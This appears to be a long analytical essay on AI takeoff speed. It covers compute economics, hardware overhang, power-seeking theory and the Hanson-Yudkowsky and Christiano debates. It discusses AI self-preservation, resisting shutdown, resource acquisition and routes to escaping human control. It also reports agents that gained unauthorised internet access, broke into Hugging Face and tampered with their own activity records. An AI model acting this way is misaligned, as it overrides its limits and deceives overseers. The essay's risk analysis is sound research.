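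Money will also run short. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of world output. OpenAI and Anthropic can outgrow the rest of the industry for a while by taking a larger share of its chips. Together they had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples, they will have about 80% within five years. Epoch AI calculates that after that, they could keep quadrupling only if the industry's investment more than doubled every year. Even doubling each year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring investment to $8 trillion in 2030, about 7% of today's world output.

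The stock would keep growing even if investment levelled off, because each year's purchases add to what is already there. Suppose spending had stayed at its 2025 level and each dollar had bought 30% more computing power every year, which is roughly the historical rate. The stock would have grown by about 87% in 2026, 60% in 2027 and 49% in 2028, before subtracting worn-out chips.

In the short run, even a lot of money buys little extra memory. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year* gives figures from the research firm Counterpoint for DRAM, the standard working memory in computers. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was nearly $200 billion, 369% higher than a year earlier, but shipments were only about 4% higher. The average price therefore rose about 4.5-fold, and each 1% of extra spending came with about 0.025% more memory.

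Herbst (2026) reports in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* that the chief executive of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, expects the worst of the shortage to last until mid-2027 and supply to match demand no earlier than late 2028. A company that sells memory benefits somewhat if buyers believe this, but the forecast is consistent with how long it takes to build a factory. In the meantime, AI companies can still get more memory by outbidding other buyers. Howell (2026) describes the resulting shortages across industries in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*.

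### Hardware overhang

A much better way to train or run AI systems could take effect within weeks if it could be used immediately on a large stock of existing chips, whereas a method that needed new chips would take effect over years. Such a stock is called a hardware overhang, and it is one of the main reasons to think a gain in capability could be sudden.

Few AI chips are idle. The hourly price of renting one rose by about 30% in early 2026, which would be surprising if many owners had chips to spare. But there can still be an overhang, because an owner can stop one job and start another. Its size depends on how many more chips a developer could take over and how much more it could do with those it already has.

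A developer could gain less compute from existing chips than the size of the world's stock suggests. Allowing for installation time, about 16 million H100-equivalents were probably working at the end of 2025. If OpenAI had taken over all of them, its compute would have risen about ninefold, which is what it would gain in 1.6 years by growing fourfold a year. The five developers with the most compute probably had just under half of the total already, so taking over the rest would have only slightly more than doubled their combined compute. Renting the rest would have cost hundreds of billions of dollars a year at existing prices, and demand on that scale would have driven prices up.

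A developer's own chips leave more room for larger training runs. California and New York use 10^26 training operations as a threshold in their laws on frontier AI, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). At 40% of their peak speed, about 32,000 H100s could do that much work in three months, and OpenAI had the equivalent of more than fifty times as many at the end of 2025. If a new method made a run ten times larger worthwhile, OpenAI could have started one without buying more chips, by diverting those it used for customers and experiments. A method that reduced the computation needed to run a finished model would help even sooner, because the developer could run more copies the same day.

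Today's scarcity therefore limits how much new hardware a developer can get, but it does not remove the overhang inside the largest companies, though using it would mean losing sales and delaying research. The overhang could also grow. Howell warns that the memory industry may later have too much capacity, as can happen when factories ordered during a shortage open after demand has weakened. If a breakthrough came at such a time, chips and memory would be cheap and plentiful.

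### Revenue that buys compute

Better models earn more money, which buys compute for the next ones. This loop is already operating at the leading companies. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, with demand strongest for coding and agents. The company was reportedly about to double its compute spending, from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Investors strengthen the loop by lending against future sales, but they could weaken it just as quickly if those sales fell short of expectations.

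The loop works differently for one company than for the whole economy. In the model that Cunningham and colleagues use, a growing company can buy more chips without much effect on their price. That assumption was reasonable when AI companies were small customers, but it is less so now. If chips cost 30% more to rent, twice the spending buys only about 1.5 times as much compute. A company can also grow by outbidding its competitors, but this adds nothing to the world's supply. AI developers as a group can keep growing only if the money pays for new factories and power plants, which makes the loop much slower for the whole economy.

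Cunningham and colleagues combine the research loop with the economic ones in a single condition:

research loop + revenue spent on training compute and data + revenue spent on research compute > 1

Their estimate for the research loop alone, with compute held fixed, was 0.56, so the two economic terms would have to add more than 0.44 for the total to exceed 1. If 1% more capability raises revenue by 0.5%, and 1% more training compute and data raises capability by 0.5%, the second term is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the third would have to be above 0.19. Both 0.5% figures are assumptions, and nobody has published good estimates of these effects.

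The condition also assumes that new compute and data rise one for one with revenue. In the memory market of 2026, most of the extra money went into higher prices instead. High prices give manufacturers a reason to add capacity, so the assumption may be reasonable over five or ten years. Over one or two years, it makes the economic loops look much stronger than they are.

### Several weak loops together

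Davidson and colleagues show that feedback loops can together produce accelerating growth even if each would fade on its own. Here is an example with invented numbers for two fields, software and hardware.

| A 1% improvement in | Speeds up software progress by | Speeds up hardware progress by |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Hardware | 0.2% | 0.6% |

If only software improves, its percentage growth rate falls, as in the earlier case with a growth exponent of 0.9, because a 10% improvement speeds up further software progress by only 9%. Hardware's growth rate falls faster when only hardware improves. But suppose that software improves by 10% while hardware improves by 7%. Software progress then speeds up by 10.4% (9% from better software and 1.4% from better hardware), and hardware progress speeds up by 7.2% (3% from better software and 4.2% from better hardware). Progress in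 each field has sped up by more than the technology has improved, so both growth rates rise.

When growth in each of two fields would fade on its own, growth in the two together accelerates if the product of the cross-effects exceeds the product of the shortfalls from 1. Here the cross-effects give 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 and the shortfalls give 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, so growth accelerates. If better hardware sped up software progress by only 0.1%, the cross-effects would give 0.03 and the acceleration would die away. An assessor who measured each field separately would miss this difference, because the results would be 0.9 and 0.6 in both cases.

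In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research, together with 5% of the work in other sectors, leads to a singularity within six years. Minimum generation times rule out a literal singularity, so the result is better read as a sign of strong acceleration. Surprisingly, even slight automation outside software can matter a great deal, because it adds to feedback loops that were already close to the threshold.

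The strengths in such a model do not determine how fast the combined loop runs. If AI progress passes the threshold only with the help of new hardware, its speed will depend on how quickly manufacturers can deliver chips, much as the speed of the reaction in Yudkowsky's reactor depended on the delayed neutrons.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself once AI does the research: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These odds suggest that chip production, the slowest loop, is the most likely to keep accelerating. One likely reason is that building a second factory takes materials and labour but no new ideas. The odds are judgments and draw on mathematical work by two of Davidson's co-authors, so they add little independent support.

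### How much weight to give hardware

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, which makes hardware look less important. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that outsiders had assumed far more. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan even thinks a developer with no limits on its research might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run.

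The figure includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic has not simply moved the compute to a later stage of training. But it covers most models, not all. In the discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), forum commenter Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. If so, the best models still depend on larger runs, and better algorithms later achieve similar results with less compute.

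A cheap training run can also result from expensive research. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. The final run uses only a small part of a company's compute, so a fall in its cost is weak evidence of how many chips the company needs.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies this point to METR's rough estimate that AI caused 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers work faster has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute for experiments. If labour and compute grew equally, labour would account for 55% of the combined speed-up on a logarithmic scale, under Greenblatt's rule for combining the two. AI's share would then be 55% of METR's 80%, or about 44%, which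 fits Tadepalli's conclusion that the true share is below half. Much of what looks like algorithmic progress may therefore depend on a growing supply of chips.

New hardware matters more over years than over months. A company whose research compute grows fourfold a year adds about 41% in three months, which would make its software research only 17% faster under the same rule. Over three years, its compute would grow 64-fold and its research would become about 6.5 times as fast, not counting any contribution from better AI researchers. New chips are therefore unlikely to cause a jump within a few months, although a company could speed up its research in that time by reassigning chips it already has. Over several years, new chips could determine whether the research loop keeps accelerating or fades. The total number of chips each developer controls and the share it gives to research would be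 much better guides to this than the size of its largest training run.

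## From cognitive power to strategic options

Better algorithms and more chips improve an AI system's ability to solve problems. What the system can do in the world also depends on its access and resources, as with the invoice-processing agent. A sufficiently capable agent might obtain more of both for itself. People disagree about whether it would have a reason to, and about how much it could achieve through intelligence alone.

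### Why almost any goal calls for resources

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, improve themselves and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives" and argued that they would be present unless designers explicitly counteracted them.

*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives the example of a chess robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. It can't win if someone unplugs it, so it has a reason to prevent that. More computing power would improve its play, and money would pay for chess books and tutors. It therefore also has a reason to break into computers and rob banks, and its goal gives it no reason to avoid theft or even murder.

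In 2012, Bostrom generalised this into the instrumental convergence thesis. It says that some things would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better cognition, better technology and more resources. He combines this thesis with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any final goal. Together they suggest that people could predict some of a superintelligence's behaviour without knowing anything about its final goals.

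The main criticism is that something can be useful without being worth pursuing. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow points out that a billion dollars would help with most people's goals, yet few people try to become billionaires, because the attempt takes too much time and will probably fail. Likewise, an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and gather resources first. Gallow argues that we also can't assume a superintelligence would give up little by acquiring resources, because what counts as a sacrifice depends on what the agent wants, and the orthogonality thesis rules out assumptions about that.

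Gallow then finds that agents with randomly chosen desires would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve their desires and give them more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, technology or resources.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that even an agent that does pursue power need not do so by every available means. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone wants to rule the world, because people also care about other things. The chess robot robs banks because its goal covers only chess. Omohundro would partly agree, since his remedy is to add cooperative goals and to build laws and enforcement around such systems. His argument works better as a warning about what designers may forget to include in an agent's goals than as a prediction about every capable agent.

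### Turner's theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave the argument a mathematical form. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, each with its own reward, and always acts so as to collect the greatest possible total. Each step into the future reduces the weight of a reward by a factor γ, which is close to 1 for a patient agent. The power of a state *s* is

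POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

*R*(*s*) is the reward for being in the current state *s*, and *V*(*s*) is the highest total reward the agent can collect from *s* onwards. The average is over all the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves only future reward, which the agent can still influence, and the factor in front converts the total into a reward per step.

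Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A switched-off agent stays in one state for ever, so its power is 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent that can settle in either of two states picks the better one, which raises its power to 2/3. With *n* states to choose from, its power is *n*/(*n* + 1), or 0.9 for nine states.

The same counting explains why such agents avoid shutdown. Suppose a very patient agent can settle in any of ten states, one of which is being switched off. Each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is the best choice for only one reward function in ten.

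The theorem doesn't assume that rewards are independent. It applies when the futures available after one action include a copy of those available after another, with the states relabelled. Whatever we believe about the agent's rewards, if we rearrange which state gets which reward in every possible way, at least as many of the rearrangements favour the action with more options as favour the one with fewer. Turner and colleagues prove this for agents that act optimally. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), later work extended the results to some agents that act less than optimally and to agents that learn goals of their own.

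Thorstad raises three objections. First, avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. Second, Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted agents would gather resources at others' expense. Third, "power" in the theorem means being well placed to achieve one's goals, and those goals could include saving the whales.

Another objection concerns how the model divides the world into states. Suppose a designer replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless ones, which Thorstad calls Dreamland, where the agent can only count sheep in different ways. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that under most reward functions, the agent does best by going there and never leaving. Either this gives designers an easy way to make agents harmless, or a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, in which case the number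 of states is little help in predicting what an agent will do.

The third objection matters most for real systems. Training doesn't give an agent its goals by randomly rearranging them. Someone who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her was never equally likely to have the opposite preference, and adding blackmail and murder to their options doesn't make them more likely to commit a crime. How reassuring this is depends on how reliably training produces the intended goals. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused for sound moral reasons. This is evidence that the model understands why doing so would be wrong, but an answer in a conversation is weak evidence of how an agent will act over a long task.

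### When the argument predicts behaviour

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends a more limited version. If an agent with unknown goals must choose between two positions, and the first lets it do everything the second does and more, it is more likely to choose the first. If the extra possibilities would also help whatever its goals were, as more money or computing power might, it will almost certainly choose the first and even take some risk to get it. Staying alive usually meets the first, weaker condition, since a living agent can generally choose to do nothing, just as if it were dead.

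Real choices seldom work like this, because most of them open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that if we know nothing about agents' goals, no complete ranking of positions by power can predict their choices. In a version of his example with ten possible outcomes, an agent chooses between two positions. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving each of the others at 1/12. The numbers below are the agent's chance of getting an outcome it likes.

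| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Likes nine of the ten outcomes | 100% | 92% |
| Likes only one | 11% | 25% |

Which position is more powerful depends on what the agent wants.

The exception is near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. Nearly every agent in Tarsney's model would prefer it to nearly any other position, unless the agent's prospects were already very good or it had to give up a great deal in the attempt. In a world of many strong competitors, where nobody can hope for that much control, the argument supports much weaker predictions. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way, but one agent's power doesn't always come at another's expense. For example, in a group of friends who would each accept anyone's choice of pizza, every one of them has absolute power over the toppings.

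### Strategic skills and decisive advantage

Near-absolute power is close to what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) quotes his definition as advantages "sufficient to enable [an AI] to achieve complete world domination". Bostrom names six skills that could lead to such an advantage. The first two columns of the table follow *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to his chapter, and the third adds what else an agent would need to use each skill.

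| Skill | Use to an agent seeking control | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Improving its own intelligence | Building up the other skills | Compute, and permission or a way to change its code or weights |
| Strategy | Reaching distant goals, overcoming opposition | Good information about opponents |
| Social manipulation | Winning support, escaping human control | Contact with people who have something to give |
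| Hacking | Taking computers, money and infrastructure | A network connection |
| Technology research | Military force, surveillance, space transport | Laboratories, materials and time |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on the rest | Accounts, customers and contracts |

An agent strong in one skill might use it to gain others. A good AI researcher, for instance, could train a more persuasive model. But Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. A model that finds security flaws faster than any person doesn't meet that standard if thousands of defenders are using similar models.

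The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a large gain in power. Bostrom points out that humans became enormously powerful after a small increase in brain size over other apes. Davis replies that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. A supercomputer might be more intelligent than a person in the way an elephant is more intelligent than a mouse, without the kind of power a person has over a mouse.

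Human history offers some support for both sides, since much of humanity's power came from accumulated knowledge rather than from greater intelligence. An AI model learns a great deal of that knowledge from human writing, but it starts without the factories, institutions and relationships that people use to apply it.

### Smaller advantages in combination

Sotala argues that an AI could be dangerous long before it was superintelligent in every field. It would need only what he calls crucial capabilities, such as social manipulation, cyberwarfare or biological warfare. How strong one of these must be to pose a danger depends on the defences of the time. Human-level intelligence can be enough, since anyone with authority over a large nuclear arsenal could start a world war.

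He also introduces a lower threshold, the major strategic advantage, which is enough power to pose a catastrophic risk, defined as ten million deaths or more. An agent with this much power might act before it could win outright. Suppose it has a 10% chance of success today and would have a 40% chance in a year, but sees an 80% chance that a rival AI will have moved first by then. Waiting gives it only an 8% chance (20% of 40%), so an agent that cared only about success would act now. Several competing AIs could therefore cause more early disasters than a single patient one, even if each was weaker.

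An agent could gain access without escaping. A company might give it control to save money or keep up with competitors, or its owners might trust it. It could even have effective control while officially remaining an adviser, if its advice had always been right and no manager wanted to risk their job by ignoring it. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) describes four routes by which AIs could gain a decisive advantage and notes that they can combine. An AI that had gradually acquired a lot of power could later find a way to gain far more.

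Having several routes does raise the overall risk. If five independent routes each had a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be almost 10%. But these routes are not independent, because all require an agent that wants power and opponents who fail to stop it. If either condition is absent, most of the routes fail at once. Sotala's scenarios are a good checklist for an assessor, but they don't supply the probabilities.

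### What agents have managed so far

Tests cover only small parts of these skills, and several of the clearest results come from older, less capable models. The results are best read as a minimum for what current models can do.

**Earning money.** Andon Labs, a company that tests agents in business, runs a simulation in which each model starts with $500 and operates a vending-machine business for a year. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000, compared with about $5,000 for Opus 4.5 a few months earlier. The company estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000. Agents did much worse at skilled freelance work. In October 2025 the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI tested agents on 240 real projects, and the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of them.

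**Persuading people.** In a study published in *Science* in December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and a better prompt by up to 27%. Tailoring the message to the individual made less difference. The most persuasive versions also made more false claims. The study did not test whether a model could get an employee to hand over money or access, which is much harder than shifting a volunteer's opinion on a policy.

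**Finding software flaws.** In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 examined the Firefox browser for two weeks and found 22 security flaws. Mozilla, the browser's developer, rated 14 of them as high severity. The model was far worse at exploiting flaws, and succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts to turn them into working attacks.

**Operating without human support.** The AI Security Institute's RepliBench, from April 2025, has 20 groups of tasks that an agent would need to master to keep itself running and spread. With ten attempts at each task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model tested, had a success rate above 50% in 15 groups, and in nine groups on the hardest versions. It had trouble passing identity checks and setting up lasting copies of itself. An agent can score well on separate tasks and still be unlikely to complete them all. If survival took four independent steps and an agent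 had a 70% chance of completing each, it would have a 24% chance of completing all four.

The most informative event of 2026 was unplanned. Chan and colleagues report that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work on security tests in isolation from one another, coordinated their efforts, gained unauthorised internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They obtained private information and tried to tamper with the records of their own activity.

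The incident shows that many agents together can gain options their developers never meant to give them, and can do so during an ordinary test. It is also better evidence about hacking than a benchmark, because the target was a real company. But the agents had been assigned hacking tasks, so the incident is weak evidence about whether an agent with an unrelated goal would seek access. It also didn't test whether the agents could earn money, win human allies or keep running once OpenAI cut off their computing.

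### Options that nobody has listed

The OpenAI agents used options that their developers had not planned for. Yudkowsky expects this to become normal. He calls a sufficiently capable agent "cognitively uncontainable", meaning that people can't hold all of its possible strategies in their heads. Noughts and crosses is containable, because anyone can list every move. A beginner at chess can't foresee a champion's plan but knows the rules. In the real world, people don't know all the rules either. Yudkowsky's example is a tenth-century craftsman who sees the complete plans for an air conditioner. The craftsman could understand every part and still not expect cold air, because nobody had yet discovered how a gas's pressure and temperature are related.

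If this is right, an assessor can't show that an agent is safe by listing the attacks they can think of and blocking each one. The difficulty grows with the gap in ability between the agent and the assessor, and it affects the choice of alignment methods as well as security.

Yet an agent that can't be predicted in detail can still have known limits. The beginner knows that the champion's bishop will stay on squares of one colour. Similarly, an agent can't exceed the computing capacity of its chips or the speed of its network connection. Such limits are more dependable than a list of forbidden strategies, provided that people have found every connection the agent can use. The Hugging Face incident shows how easily they can miss one. Uncontainability is also no evidence that a winning strategy exists. The craftsman would have been wrong to rule out a machine that cools air, but also wrong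 to believe in every machine an inventor promised.

### What intelligence can't supply by itself

Missing information is one limit. In long-range forecasting, small errors in what a forecaster knows grow until they swamp the prediction, and extra computing doesn't supply the missing information. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that highly educated experts were no better at long-term political forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. Over shorter periods there is more room to improve. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* reports scores from the forecasting contest mentioned earlier, where 0.5 was equivalent to guessing and 0 was perfect. The best amateurs scored 0.25 after the first year, compared with 0.37 for the other entrants, and reached 0.07 by the end of the second.

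A small advantage can also be worth a lot if an agent can use it repeatedly. Someone who wins 55% of their bets will come out ahead about 82% of the time over a hundred bets, and almost always over a thousand. This favours an agent that trades or tries many minor frauds, but it helps much less in a single confrontation that the agent must win.

People need feedback to become experts, and machines probably do too. Weather forecasters and chess players improve because they soon find out whether they were right, while intelligence analysts and stockbrokers often don't and gain little from long experience. Hacking should therefore be among the easier strategic skills for an AI to learn, since it can practise against test systems thousands of times and see at once whether it got in. Overcoming a government should be harder to learn, because an AI would have almost no chance to practise it.

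Chan and colleagues note that even AI systems that are generally more capable than people might not greatly speed up technological progress, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulatory approval all take time. These delays can hurt defenders more than attackers. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture and distribute a vaccine and give it to each recipient.

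An agent also depends on infrastructure that people run. It can rent or steal time on existing computers within hours, but it can't quickly replace the factories and power plants that supply them. Until robots can maintain this infrastructure, an agent that disabled human society would soon lose its electricity and spare parts. A well-informed agent therefore has a reason to delay an open conflict, though a badly informed agent might still start one, with disastrous results.

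Organised opposition is the limit most likely to change. One reader, commenting on the guide to Bostrom's chapter, predicts that if an AI became so good at trading that it began to take over the stock market, governments would close the exchanges, or make people turn up in person and sign on paper, before they let one trader own everything. Wealth and legal authority last only as long as other people recognise them. If similar AI systems are widely available, defenders can use them too. Chan and colleagues think that better technology could even increase stability in fields where defence has the advantage.

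But they also warn that checks on power work only while no one can vastly out-think and out-execute everyone else. A state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and rivals who saw this coming might attack first. Automation also weakens opposition. Until now, anyone who wanted to seize power has needed soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and each of them could refuse. Every essential job that an organisation hands to AI leaves fewer people who could refuse, whether a person or an AI is seeking power.

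## Sudden or gradual gains: the dispute and the record

People can organise against an AI that is gaining power only if they notice in time, so much depends on how quickly AI goes from having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. Forecasters call this transition a takeoff. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. Forecasters also disagree about a separate issue, whether one project would pull far ahead of the rest. The whole industry could speed up together within months, or one company could build an unbeatable lead over ten years.

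### The 2008 debate

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about both issues in blog posts collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is their word for very rapid self-improvement by a single AI.

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to develop a set of tools that improve one another and to keep the improvements to itself until it can dominate most industries. The closest real example he knew of was Douglas Engelbart's team, which demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart wanted computer tools to speed up the design of better tools, and understood earlier than almost anyone what those tools would look like. But the team never became radically productive, lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson's explanation was that a useful tool requires thousands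 of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

Hanson therefore expected AI companies to advance together, copying and buying from one another. A single competitor is more likely to pull far ahead if quality depends on a few crucial design choices, if early wins make later ones easier, and if little information leaks out. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes Hanson's later description of the scenario he doubts, in which a small team with tiny resources finds one big innovation in AI software.

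Yudkowsky replied that past growth is a poor guide because the things producing it hardly changed. Cats and butterflies did not redesign the natural selection that produced them, and the people who invented science had much the same brains as the first farmers. An AI that could rewrite itself completely would have no such fixed part. Its progress should then either die out or accelerate enormously, since a steady pace would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. He also considered human timescales a narrow range for that progress to fall within. A two-gigahertz processor performs about 10^15 steps in a week and nearly 10^19 in a century, a difference of less than four powers of ten.

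That comparison assumes that processor speed determines the rate of progress, but AI developers in 2026 wait months for training runs and compete for chips. The middle ground is also wider than Yudkowsky supposed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate a research loop within it that is too weak to sustain itself but strong enough to more than double the rate of progress.

Hanson objected that growth usually involves dozens of factors that speed one another up, yet total growth still tends to be steadily exponential. He calculated that taking over the world within a week would require about sixty doublings of capability. Yudkowsky rejected that figure. He expected an AI to reach a critical point after years of work, then improve by a factor of between a hundred and a million before it could build molecular machines. He added that his argument would hold even if the takeoff lasted two years. Hanson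 pointed out that if people noticed such an AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but not unheard of.

### Returns on reinvested cognition

In 2013 Yudkowsky restated the dispute in terms of what an AI gets back when it spends its thinking on improving its own thinking. He described three possible outcomes:

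| Outcome | Reason to expect it | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| Fizzle | Each equal gain in performance takes exponentially more computing | Even AI as able as a great scientist adds little, and life goes on much as before |
| Combustion | AI joins an economy that already turns discoveries into more discoveries | World growth rises gradually, until output doubles every month to every year |
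| Explosion | AI can reinvest in its own size, speed and basic algorithms, which people never could | One AI improves vastly before anyone has to build a new chip factory |

In the fizzle, returns are logarithmic. Suppose an AI invests 1,000 units of work and gets back the natural logarithm of that amount, 6.908 units. If it adds those to the original 1,000 and invests the total, it gets back 6.915 units, and another round again returns 6.915. Yudkowsky attributes roughly the second outcome to Hanson and defends the third himself.

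Yudkowsky's main evidence for the third is human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so each gain in intelligence apparently did not require exponentially more natural selection. He admits that this argument is greatly oversimplified. The difficulty of producing a change through natural selection is also weak evidence of how difficult it will be for engineers. Data on AI research are now a better guide, though estimates of the returns to that research still fall on both sides of the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

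### Christiano's test

In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, quotes a similar condition with an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% today. Christiano's slow takeoff would still transform the world within a few years, so Bostrom would call it moderate.

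Christiano expected a slow takeoff because people usually build a weaker version of a technology first. Before there is an incredibly powerful AI, there should be a very powerful one that already speeds up economic growth a great deal. Investors have a reason to fund the weaker AI first, because if a certain sum could train an AI able to take over the world, half that sum could probably have trained an enormously profitable one six months earlier.

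The test measures how fast output grows, not how smoothly. Suppose that AI can replace human workers perfectly, that human output grows by 3% a year, and that AI output starts near zero and triples every year. The first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI produces almost as much as people do. Total output has already grown about 2.2-fold in the previous four years, so the takeoff counts as slow. If AI output grows tenfold each year instead, the first one-year doubling begins when AI produces only about 12% as much as people. Total output has then grown by just 26% in the previous four years, so the takeoff counts as fast. In both cases, AI output grows at a steady rate throughout.

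Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) contains Yudkowsky's section-by-section comments on Christiano's essay and the conversation that followed. Yudkowsky accepted that weaker versions come first but denied that they have a proportionate effect. His example was that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. This is a little unfair, because a currency's success depends heavily on how many people already use it. The first self-sustaining nuclear reactor is a better example, since earlier assemblies of uranium produced no useful power.

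He also doubted that a weaker AI would show up in world output, even if it was very capable. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves almost no time if trials and approval take months, and an AI that can build houses is no use where building them is illegal. This is a serious problem for the test, because regulation could keep output growing at its usual rate while AI capability rose gradually for years. The takeoff would then count as fast because the economy had responded late.

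### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky's favourite example of a sudden gain is the human species. Chimpanzees share most of our brain design, but they cannot build even a spacecraft that gets part of the way to the Moon. Abilities that evolved for chipping stone axes and outwitting other people turned out to be general enough for nuclear engineering. A small change in an AI's design might likewise make it capable in many new fields at once.

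Christiano replied that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction rather than usefulness, and that a quality not under selection can change abruptly. AI developers do select for usefulness, so if general intelligence is very useful, they will accept slower or more expensive systems to get a weak form of it early. AI progress should then look smoother than progress did in evolution.

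Yudkowsky thought this explained away the human case but didn't show what the curve for AI would look like. Even if evolution selected for different things than developers do, its results show that there are designs in which a small change brings a huge range of new abilities, and developers might come across one. A reader of Christiano's essay raised a version of the argument that was harder to answer, pointing out that most people have brains about as large as John von Neumann's but are far worse at inventing things. Christiano conceded that his reply was somewhat weaker here, because evolution came closer to selecting for technical ability in humans than in chimpanzees.

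Language models have so far developed more as Christiano expected. Early models could attempt almost anything but did most of it badly, and they improved from one generation to the next. However, this is evidence about one family of designs, and Yudkowsky's point was about designs nobody has found yet.

### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts also searched the history of other technologies for sudden jumps. It found ten events, including the first nuclear weapons, that each put some measure of progress more than a century ahead of its previous trend, and 53 smaller or less certain jumps. Large jumps are therefore uncommon but do happen, so ruling one out for AI requires a specific reason.

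These numbers can't be converted directly into odds for AI, because the researchers looked for technologies that seemed likely to have jumped. A jump in one measure may also have little effect on the economy. Nuclear weapons greatly increased the power of explosives without doubling world output. Yudkowsky's AI examples, AlphaGo (which plays Go) and AlphaFold 2 (which predicts the shapes of proteins), both far exceeded expectations, but neither changed the economy's growth rate.

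### What each side predicted in 2021

Yudkowsky predicted that world output would keep growing at around 5% a year, without doubling in any four-year period, until an AI suddenly transformed or destroyed the world. He expected AI that was mediocre at improving itself to appear about a month, or possibly an hour, before AI that was great at it. He reasoned that a feedback loop, such as the one in a nuclear reactor, behaves very differently just above its threshold than just below it.

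Christiano expected years of increasingly obvious disruption, but he was less certain than his reputation suggested. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he gave a fast takeoff a chance of about one in three, and the more extreme world that Yudkowsky imagined a chance of 10% to 20%.

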